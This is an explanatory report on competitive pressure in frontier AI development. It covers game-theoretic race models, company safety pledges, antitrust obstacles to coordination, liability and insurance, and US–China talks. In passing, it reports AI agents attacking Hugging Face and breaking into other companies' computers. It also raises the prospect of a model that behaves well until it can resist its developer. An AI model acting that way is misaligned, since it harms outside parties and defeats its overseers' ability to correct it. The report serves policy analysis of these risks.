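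A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one of two teams with m = 1 and e = 1 cuts its safety, s, by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Each extra win is worth s, because the AI works with probability s and the team would otherwise have got nothing, so the cut gains it 0.01 × s. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and those wins now carry an extra 0.01 risk of disaster, so it also loses 0.005. If s is 0.9, the gain is 0.009, so the team is better off cutting. The other team reasons in the same way, and both keep cutting until s reaches 0.5, where the gain equals the loss and the chance of disaster is 50%.

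With five teams, the same cut still adds 0.01 to a team's chance of winning. But the team would have won only one time in five, so the extra risk costs it just 0.002. Safety falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. In general, each unit of safety a team gives up gains it se/m and costs it 1/n, where n is the number of teams. Setting the two equal gives:

s = m/(en) if m is less than en, and s = 1 otherwise

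At this level, no team can do better if only that team changes its safety level, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The following chances of disaster come from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, who published their results as graphs.

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, m = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
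| Five teams, m = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, half the enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, capability matters twice as much (m = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A small increase in enmity can turn these zeros into a sizeable risk. With m = 1 and two teams, full safety is the best choice only if enmity is 0.5 or lower. At 0.6, the chance of disaster is 17%.

The race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. If everyone knows every team's capability and e = 1, the runner-up would take almost any risk to win, so the leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. A lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. When two teams have randomly drawn capabilities, the average gap between them is a third, so the average chance of disaster is two-thirds.

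This complicates the case for making AI companies more open, because rivals can use an outside report on a company's progress to judge how hard they need to push. But the teams in the model learn only about each other's capability, while real evaluators can also report on precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can get in the way of the trust teams would need to reach an agreement.

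The numbers depend heavily on other assumptions. The model assumes that there is a single finish line, that each increase in safety slows a team down by the same amount, and that each team knows exactly how dangerous its shortcuts are. Teams choose only once, no laws constrain them, and customers don't avoid careless teams. The 50% figure also requires teams to hate losing as much as they hate a disaster. An executive who thinks AI could kill everyone is unlikely to see a competitor's success as equally bad. When teams mind losing less, a race can still make them less careful, but not necessarily reckless. With two teams and an enmity of 0.1, the chance of disaster is zero if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and about 10% if every team knows them all.

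### Would a worse catastrophe slow the race?

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that rivals do not take more care as the possible disaster gets worse if it would hit everyone. He writes about two states, but the reasoning would apply to two companies as well.

Whoever deploys a powerful AI first pays a cost, I. With probability π the AI is safe and yields a prize, V, of which the player that comes second gets a share, S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player D. The expected payoffs are:

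First: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

Both lines include the same expected harm from the catastrophe, (1 − π)D, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is therefore better whenever V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π), however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose that deploying costs 1, the AI is safe half the time, the winner keeps the whole prize and a catastrophe costs each player 100. With a prize of 50, deploying first is worth 25 − 50 − 1 = −26, while coming second is worth −50. Both players expect to lose, but the first loses less, so each wants to be first. The same is true for any prize above 2, although deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize is above 102. Tan calls the range between 2 and 102 the "suicide region". If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the top of the range would rise to 1,002 and the bottom would stay at 2.

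The cancellation assumes that someone will deploy anyway, with the same chance of catastrophe whoever it is, so holding back protects nobody. If holding back meant that nobody deployed, the player would compare −26 with 0 and wait. That could happen if a law bound both players, if the rival were years behind, or if the rival were just as frightened. Tan contrasts his race with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes it more cautious. He also cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players decide before the race starts, and mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of going first.

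In Tan's equations, AI becomes safer the longer developers work on it. But he compares going first with going second at a single moment, so the comparison leaves out any safety gained from a delay.

The risk of catastrophe also stops cancelling out if a company thinks it is more careful than its rival, but in that case the risk gives it a reason to go faster. Suppose the company believes its own AI would be safe 60% of the time and its rival's only 50%. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, going first cuts the expected loss from 50 to 40, which would justify deploying even if the prize were worthless. If the company thought its rival was more careful, it would have a reason to wait. But people who start AI companies rarely do so because they trust the existing ones. Amodei, for example, left OpenAI to start a more safety-focused company.

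Tan's main remedy is to share the prize, so that losing isn't so bad. In the example, the loser would have to get about 49.5% of the prize to remove the suicide region. He also wants whoever deploys first to put up money, which they would lose if they skipped an independent safety check.

Tan predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race, since the winner would still take everything. The summer of 2026 provided mixed evidence for this. OpenAI stopped some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, which a company in the race Tan describes would have no reason to do, but its first pause lasted only two weeks.

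### Do AI companies behave as if they were in a race?

Anthropic's safety framework is the clearest sign that rivals affect how much caution a company will promise. In the original 2023 version, Anthropic committed to pausing if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it withdrew that pledge and made pausing depend on whether it had a significant lead over its competitors.

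The new condition closely resembles the race in which everyone knows everyone's capability, where the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. If every company adopted it, only the leader would ever have to pause, and only while it was well ahead. No company would have to pause in a close race, which would be the most dangerous kind.

By June, Anthropic had also pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches, whose author called it "a pledge that never has to be kept". He also quotes a warning in the company's October filing for its stock-market listing that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost revenue. The warning shows that Anthropic thinks safety measures could hurt its business, but not that it has cut back on them, because companies list almost every conceivable risk in these filings.

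Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, but it thinks the law should require every AI company to wait 60 to 90. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep pace. Anthropic calls the shorter wait an experiment and may lengthen it, so competition might not be the only reason, but it's hard to think of another reason for a company to wait less time than it thinks the law should require.

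The Future of Life Institute gave its highest grades to the three companies that lead the field, which also fits the idea that only leaders can put much effort into safety. Likewise, when each team in the race knows only its own capability, the strongest teams take the most precautions. But richer companies can also pay more people to write safety documents, and the index's treatment of open models, which Mistral has complained about, may explain some of the low grades.

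Some of Anthropic's behaviour doesn't fit a winner-takes-all race. The company says it probably lost much of its lead by holding back Mythos for four months. Yet in September Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described it as "currently winning that AI race", with two consecutive profitable quarters and a stock-market listing on the way. A company that can lose months and still be ahead has some room to be careful. It might have less if AI systems start to build their own successors, because a small lead could then quickly become too large for rivals to close.

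### What do experts think competition does?

Many specialists think this competition is among the most serious dangers in AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked them about developers or states rushing to build and use AI for strategic or economic advantage, and so becoming more likely to release unsafe systems. This risk scored 3.49 on a scale of harm from 1 to 5, level with two others at the top of the list of 24: dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. On average, the specialists put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6% if little changed, and about 7% if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions.

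The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025. It had 272 participants from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds.

Experts rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about, so those who rated competition may have been unusually worried about it. When all participants could choose the three risks that concerned them most, competition wasn't among the five most popular choices. A rushed release could also meet the study's low bar for a catastrophe by costing $100 billion, without coming close to killing everyone.

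The fall from 16.6% to 7% was one of the largest in the study. Experts may think that a race is fairly easy to restrain, or the risk may have fallen further simply because it started high. The study can't show which. It also didn't test whether companies under more competitive pressure take fewer precautions. It does show that experts find this mechanism convincing, and several of them named race pressure and first-mover advantages as causes of the worst risks.

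### Can companies agree to slow down?

In July 2026, employees of AI companies argued in an open letter that if nobody can slow down alone without falling too far behind, the natural solution is to slow down together. Amodei linked to the letter in September when he proposed "pacing the frontier". In the first of his two essays on the subject, he warned of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives".

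Amodei's plan had three steps. The first was embedded evaluators, the only step Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for anyone else. The second was for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they develop AI, and the third was for governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that a company that slowed down as much on its own would sacrifice some.

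Amodei also said he didn't support the pause others proposed in 2023 because he thought AI models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it well. He changed his mind because of the Hugging Face attack and the growing use of AI to build AI, so competition explains why he wants others to join him better than it explains why he came to support a slowdown when he did.

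By November, Amodei was willing to do a little more alone. In the second essay, he called the training delay and the 14-day wait first steps towards a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, limit recursive self-improvement and slow the general pace. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes him writing in September that regulation was the best way to slow down because it would cover companies that refused to cooperate. But laws take time, so he wanted companies to start setting standards together in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

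*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that rivals Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of the plan within hours. Their endorsements are what you would expect if they felt trapped in a race that none of them had chosen. Endorsing the plan also didn't require any of them to slow down yet, because a promise to slow down with everyone else has no effect until everyone else does.

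American competition law is one obstacle to companies agreeing to slow down. The Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust law, punishes rivals that agree to produce less, because they normally do it to raise prices. The law firm Holland & Knight writes in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a pact to develop AI more slowly could look like an illegal agreement to restrict output or hold back innovation. Existing protections for joint research would only partly cover such a pact, the firm says, and companies could also face private lawsuits and questions about their duties to shareholders. Amodei therefore asked the government for a waiver that would let companies discuss joint limits.

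In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. The American Conservative argues that the plan would create a cartel, because established companies can afford to comply with expensive rules and newcomers can't. It also warns that the plan could harm open-source models, which may be the biggest long-term threat to Anthropic's and OpenAI's business.

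The plan could still be a good idea even if these critics are right about who would profit. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, reducing the number of teams from five to two cuts the chance of disaster from 80% to 50%. The same change in a real market would probably raise prices and give the remaining companies more power. Whether someone accepts that trade or sees only a cartel depends on how likely they think extinction is. Karpf accepts that the race is dangerous but objects to letting Amodei decide how fast it goes. A law that applied to every frontier developer would meet his objection and avoid the antitrust problem, though it might still be harder on newcomers.

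Companies that agreed to slow down would also need a way to detect cheating. Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, since each party could still gain by breaking the agreement. Embedded evaluators could help by checking whether rivals had slowed down. Tan expects reliable monitoring to ease the pressure to race while every company is far from winning, because the leader can see that it has time to be careful. Near the end of the race, monitoring could increase the pressure, because a company that saw its rival about to win might rush to release an unsafe system.

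Competition law allows a company to slow down on its own, or to lobby for a law that would make all companies slow down. This gives some support to Irving's complaint that companies exaggerate the coordination problem. A company that says it can't slow down unless its rivals do should at least be asking for binding rules, as Amodei has done.

### Do investors and customers punish caution?

Anthropic's shares rose on 30 November, when it announced that it had put off training its next model, which suggests that delays don't always hurt a company, even when it faces competition. The shares opened roughly 7% higher, as Nolan reports, and were later up about 10% at $101.10, according to Global News.

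Investors could have good reasons to like a delay of this kind. Tighter security for a model's weights protects the company's most valuable property, and a company that avoids a scandal may avoid harsh regulation. Six weeks might be a short wait for these benefits. If investors think this way, executives have less excuse for rushing.

But this was one company on one day, and other things could have affected the share price. Tech Trenches points out that MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. The company hadn't confirmed them, and some experts thought they were overblown, but investors could easily have taken them as a sign of technical progress.

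The shares had also been trading for less than two weeks and were already volatile. They had dipped below their initial price of $83 the week before. A 10% rise to $101.10 implies a previous close of about $92, so they had already gained more than 10% from their low before this announcement. The delay wasn't entirely news either, given the October filing. The price rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution, although it counts against the claim that they always punish it. It's also a poor guide to what would happen if a company stopped for a year while its rivals kept releasing better models.

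Customers may reward some kinds of safety too. A bank would probably pay more for a model that keeps its data private and doesn't break into other companies' computers. But it has little reason to pay extra for a lower chance of human extinction, because it would benefit just as much if other customers paid instead. Competition for customers should therefore improve the safety they notice much more than the safety that protects everyone.

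### Can there be a race to the top?

In a "race to the top", competition would make AI safer instead. Responsible companies would attract better staff. Amodei also expects them to publish safety methods that others can copy and to help the public demand more from the whole industry. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of them drawn by one of its responsible practices. When one accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them. He says that after a few people do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

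He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind, which is the reasoning that makes Tan's confident company deploy first. But he admits there is "a real tension", because the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's influence on its rivals is a bad deal, because it encourages them to build superintelligence sooner as well as to adopt better practices, and he considers even Anthropic's own practices woefully inadequate. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set a good example from second place. He also has doubts about the recruits, who might praise a practice because they think doing so will help them get a job at Anthropic.

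Former supporters of the company have made similar complaints. Several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, according to Nolan, and some say it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. On 19 November, when its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to them. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, said in a statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. These critics may know the company well, but neither they nor Amodei can show how fast its rivals would have moved without it. Amodei's whole argument depends on Anthropic having made the industry safer than it would otherwise have been.

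The industry's record partly supports each side. Rivals followed Anthropic in publishing safety frameworks, and OpenAI followed it in accepting embedded evaluators. These are improvements, but they don't slow a company down much. Promises to pause could slow it far more, and Anthropic and its main American rivals have weakened or dropped those promises. The 14-day wait will be a better test of whether companies copy precautions that slow them down, because a rival that adopts it goes without its best model's help for two weeks.

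## Who would pay for a catastrophe?

A company with no rivals could still do too little to prevent a catastrophe, because most of the harm would fall on people who don't own it, work for it or buy anything from it. Economists call such harm an externality. In the standard example, a factory owner saves money by not installing a filter, and people downstream get sick from the polluted river.

Bengio and colleagues describe the same market failure in AI. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread over many people, appears late or is hard to trace to its source. For example, when someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without their consent, the developer does not pay for the harm to the victim.

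Courts are supposed to correct this by making whoever causes harm pay for it, but it is unclear how well that will work for AI. A victim may struggle to show which design choice caused the harm, since companies don't publish everything about how they manage risk. The developer, the firm that built an app on its model, the business that used the app and the individual user could all blame one another.

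Even if courts solved these problems and always held the developer liable for all the damage, some of it would still go uncompensated, because a company can't pay more than it has.

### How much can a company lose?

Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, and its AI might cause a disaster that costs $100 trillion, a little less than the world economy produces in a year. A safety measure would cut the chance of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The measure is worth 0.001 × $100 trillion, or $100 billion, to society. But the company can lose only $1 trillion, so the measure is worth only $1 billion to the company. If the measure costs $2 billion, a company that cares only about money will turn it down, even though the benefit to society would be 50 times the cost.

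A company that couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause is called judgment-proof. The table shows what the same safety measure would be worth for disasters of different sizes.

| Cost of the disaster | Value of the measure to society | Value to a company worth $1 trillion | Company's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $20 million | $20 million | 100% |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $1 billion | 100% |
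| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion | 10% |
| $100 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion | 1% |

The measure in the last row would be worth only $10 million to a start-up valued at $10 billion. Counting the future profits it would lose in bankruptcy doesn't close the gap, because its market value already reflects the profits investors expect.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of this effect. He also asks whether AI developers could pay $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, but several start-ups probably couldn't. To his surprise, he concludes that being judgment-proof isn't the industry's main problem. His conclusion is reasonable for the disasters in the top row, but no company could pay for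 those in the bottom row.

After extinction there would be no victims to sue and no court to hear them, so the threat of lawsuits gives developers no incentive to prevent it. Lawsuits over smaller accidents could still help. Trout argues that if survivable and existential catastrophes tend to go together, preventing survivable ones should also help prevent existential ones. For existential risks, he has suggested that governments charge developers a premium based on how dangerous their work is. This would really be a tax, since nobody would be left to collect a payout, and the money could go towards safety. It would be hard to decide how much to charge, because nobody can measure the risk.

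### Why might countries leave prevention to others?

Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk is a global public good, which means everyone benefits whether or not they helped pay for it. Markets and countries both tend to supply too little of such goods. The United States has about 4% of the world's population. If it alone paid for a safeguard against extinction, about 96% of the living people it protected would be foreigners, and their governments would be tempted to let it pay. Future generations would benefit too, perhaps more than anyone alive today, but they can't vote or offer to share the cost.

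The countries that could do most to prevent a catastrophe also gain most from AI. According to Bengio and colleagues, the United States produced 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 and China 24.2%. Most other countries share the danger but have no leading developer to regulate. A country that has one may worry that stricter rules would drive the company abroad.

But a large country has enough at stake to pay for a lot of prevention by itself. If a measure cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would save about 340,000 American lives on average. At $10 million a life, which is less than the figure the US Department of Transportation has used in recent years, that is worth $3.4 trillion to the United States alone. So the public-good argument explains why a small country might do little, but not why the American government hasn't done more. Officials would also have to doubt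 the risk, doubt that the measure would work, or have some other reason to hold back.

### Why do companies neglect research on rare disasters?

Customers mostly reward the safety they notice, and Trout thinks this shapes research too. A company that stops its model from inventing facts will win business, but nobody can tell when research has prevented a rare disaster.

Rivals can also copy safety research. Suppose a new way to detect deceptive models would cost $300 million to develop and be worth $100 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain $500 million, but none would gain enough to pay for it alone. Trout expects this to hold back exploratory work the most, including the search for AI designs with mathematical guarantees of safety. Companies have more reason to improve methods they already use in their products.

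Managers tend to hold a job for a few years and report to investors every quarter. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, an executive who stays for five years has about a 95% chance of leaving before it happens. People also tend to treat very small probabilities as zero. The company most willing to push ahead may be the one that most underestimates the danger, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

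Trout has less evidence that companies neglect this research. He cites press reports of developers that rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing the model. He also cites the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, in which 70% of researchers wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. When the question's examples of safety research included work on biased AI, about as many wanted safety research prioritized more, but fewer wanted it prioritized "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected, but it is a weak one because the survey asked researchers about the field's priorities, not about what companies spend.

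### Could insurers make AI companies more careful?

Trout proposes compulsory insurance as a remedy. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and could profit from such a law, though he says the company didn't fund the research.

Insurance can turn a remote danger into a yearly expense. Suppose a developer has to carry $2 billion of cover, and its insurer thinks there is a 2% chance each year of having to pay all of it. The premium would have to be at least $40 million. If the developer halved the risk, it could save $20 million every year, which would give even an executive who planned to leave in three years a reason to reduce the risk.

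Insurers can also inspect their customers, refuse to cover careless ones and pay for safety research. American car insurers set up an institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash, and they lobbied the government to require airbags.

But a company insured against a loss has less reason to prevent it, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurance makes people safer only if the insurer's efforts to prevent harm outweigh this effect. The pollution research Trout reviews suggests they often do for catastrophes such as oil spills. For small, frequent pollution, insurance helped a little at best and sometimes made things worse. Insurers can also save money by helping customers avoid blame. In cybersecurity, they have hired lawyers who buried damaging information. This would be less useful under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm it causes even if it wasn't careless.

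Trout thinks a badly designed insurance law would achieve very little. If it required many companies to buy $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI harm, insurers would exclude catastrophes where they could and do little research before claims came in. The biggest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries.

He would instead require a few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes, and ban them from buying it from their own subsidiaries. He expects ordinary insurers to refuse policies much above $500 million. He therefore thinks the government should encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make the insurance industry provide more expensive cover if they don't.

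The American nuclear industry did something similar. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, power companies realised that one careless operator could ruin the reputation of them all. They set up an institute to inspect their plants and a mutual insurer that now covers only the institute's members. This is one of the best examples of an industry policing itself, but it took an accident to bring it about, and nuclear operators already had liability insurance by then. Federal officials could also revoke a careless operator's licence, a threat that American AI developers don't face.

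Even the law Trout prefers would add very little financial incentive to prevent extinction. An insurer with a $2 billion policy can't lose more than $2 billion, so the safety measure in the first example would be worth $2 million to it. The larger benefit would come from experts whose job is to look for catastrophic risks, including the smaller accidents that might lead to bigger ones.

Those experts would still miss some dangers. Trout finds that insurers are fairly good at pricing catastrophes they know to look for, such as nuclear accidents, but were surprised by the September 11 attacks and the long Covid lockdowns. Insurers are also worse at reducing deliberate harm than accidents, which makes insurance a poor defence against someone who uses AI to build a weapon.

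### What does AI insurance cover now?

According to Trout, insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most of the AI failures seen so far, such as copyright violations and false statements by chatbots. But those policies almost certainly exclude catastrophes involving warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, or the failure of critical infrastructure.

Insurers have also started to exclude more ordinary AI risks. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes a standard exclusion, available since January 2026, that removes coverage for injuries and property damage caused by generative AI from a business's general liability policy. Insurers don't have to use it, and many AI losses still fall under traditional policies, as the law firm Jones Day (2026) notes in *“A-Eye” On Coverage*.

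AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. But AIG said it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, according to *The coverage gap* in the newsletter aicentral.

Insurers sell specialised AI policies, but the cover is small compared with what a leading developer could owe. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, says the biggest AI companies would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

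Insurers are particularly worried about many claims arriving at once. A managing director at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could handle a single $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's mistake.

Anthropic gave investors a similar warning before its stock-market listing. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, the company wrote that a catastrophic AI incident might be more than any single insurer could cover, and potentially more than "the insurance industry in the aggregate" could. Trout puts the surplus available to American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion. All of it together would cover about 1% of the cost of the $100 trillion disaster.

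Insurers also avoid risks they don't know how to price, so their reluctance doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely. It does mean victims and taxpayers would bear most of the cost if one happened. Some people in the industry want the US government to promise to cover the largest losses. Unless developers paid a fair price for that promise, it would give them even less reason to be careful.

### Don't companies already have enough to lose?

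Extinction would kill the people who run AI companies and their shareholders along with everyone else, so they have a reason to prevent it even though nobody would be left to sue them. But they may count only the danger to themselves and the people they love. Climbers on Mount Everest have accepted roughly a 1% risk of death to reach the summit. An executive might accept the same risk to build the most important technology in history, but would also be imposing it on everyone else on Earth. Fear for their own lives would also motivate executives less to prevent a disaster that would mostly kill strangers, such as a pandemic that a rich person could wait out somewhere safe.

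Small incidents already cost companies money. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, sued Google for at least $110 million, claiming that one of Google's AI summaries had spread false statements about it. Cases like this encourage developers to fix common faults, which can also make a catastrophe less likely if it would start in the same way as a smaller accident. For example, stopping AI agents from breaking into other companies' computers also makes a more serious escape less likely. But lawsuits won't help with a danger that causes no harm until it is too late, such as a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist its developer.

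A damaged reputation can cost a company much more than a lawsuit. Trout thinks an AI accident comparable to Three Mile Island could make the whole industry shrink or collapse. That gives companies a strong reason to prevent accidents, including many that would never lead to a large award in court. But a company can't lose more than its entire value through reputational damage either, so the bottom two rows of the table stay the same.

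AI companies also share a reputation to some extent. If one of five equally sized companies were careless and destroyed public trust in all of them, the other four would bear four-fifths of the losses. The leading developers have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, that could help them police one another, but Trout says it has "a very long way to go" before it can do what the nuclear institute does.

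## Does rivalry between the United States and China block limits on AI?

A law could make every American AI company slow down together, so that none lost ground to the others, but it wouldn't bind companies in China. Scribner (2026) writes in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* that any move to slow American companies risks giving China an advantage.

The argument that rivalry blocks limits on AI has three steps. Each government expects the country that leads in AI to gain military and economic power. Each fears that if it holds its own companies back, the other will take the lead. Neither can check whether the other is holding back, so neither can put much trust in a promise to slow down together. At the extreme, according to Chatham House, a London think tank, the winner would gain a superintelligence that gave it an advantage no rival could match. A government that believes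 this would see losing the race as an existential risk too.

### Would either side slow down if the other did?

People often call this kind of race a prisoner's dilemma, as Scribner does when describing AI companies. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both slowed down. But the rivals could be in a stag hunt, where each side would slow down if it were sure the other would too. The table shows invented payoffs for one government in each game.

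| Outcome for one government | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 4 |
| It races and the other slows down | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It slows down and the other races | 0 | 0 |

The only difference between the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt is that a government would rather win alone in the first and slow down together with its rival in the second. Suppose that in the stag hunt a government gets 4 if both sides slow down, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it slows down alone. If the other side slows down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so slowing down is better if p is above two-thirds. Good inspections could end this race by making each side confident enough that the other will slow down.

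In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better at any value of p, so inspections achieve nothing unless cheating is also penalized. A government gains 1 by racing while the other slows down. If inspectors catch half of all cheating, the penalty must exceed 2 to deter it.

The game the two countries are in depends largely on how dangerous their leaders think AI is. A president who expects to lose control of his own country's superintelligence has little reason to want to build it first. Trump says he worries about losing to China and not about extinction, which puts him closer to the prisoner's dilemma. His position may fit neither game, because someone who thinks the danger is imaginary might prefer a race to a joint slowdown, however good the inspections were.

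China has a different reason to be wary, because it is behind and a joint slowdown could keep it in second place. When Amodei proposed pacing frontier AI development in September, a Chinese government spokesperson dismissed the idea as unfair and as an attempt to hold back Chinese competition, according to WBJB's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026).

### What have the two governments said and done?

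In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In July the White House published an AI plan subtitled "Winning the Race". China published a plan for global AI governance the same month and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. Its leaders talk more about safety than Trump does, but they aren't slowing down either. WBJB reports that the Chinese government wants AI in 90% of key industrial sectors by 2030.

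Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reports that former American officials saw the talks as a way to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. So even a government determined to race may want to talk, though talking in order to learn about the other side also gives that side a reason to reveal as little as possible.

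On the morning of his next summit with Xi, in Washington on 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. The summit still produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the White House announcement quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). In mid-November, public statements still didn't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

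The channel could prevent a war that nobody wanted. For example, if a Chinese AI system broke into an American power company during a test, the US government might mistake the accident for an attack unless China warned it. But the warning would come after something had gone wrong, and it wouldn't make anyone's AI easier to control.

Sharing ways to test models would do more to prevent a loss of control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the leaders' third meeting that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A country can teach a rival how to test models for deception without showing it how to build a better model, although some tests for dangerous skills could also help people who want to use them.

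Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry's account said the countries should keep AI under human control but mentioned no military limits. Xi had already agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side has explained how the new understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

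The day after the meeting, Trump told reporters that super intelligence might be "too super" and that he and Xi would set up "some joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This was a change of tone, since EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he had opposed global rules on AI in Shenzhen. He may be willing to make a deal with Xi but not with everyone else.

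Trump gave no details, so the guardrails count only as "announced". He may also struggle to keep a promise to Beijing. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Trump had less room to deliver after his party's losses in the midterm elections. The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

### Do chip controls help?

The United States has also tried to slow AI development in China without its agreement. It has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip that was no longer Nvidia's best. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department extended the controls to chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries.

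Exporters now need a licence if a data centre will give companies based in China more computing power than about 750 H100 or H200 chips provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit is low enough that 750 H100s, running at 40% of their maximum speed, would take more than ten years to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. A low limit makes it harder for a company to assemble a large amount of computing power from many small rentals.

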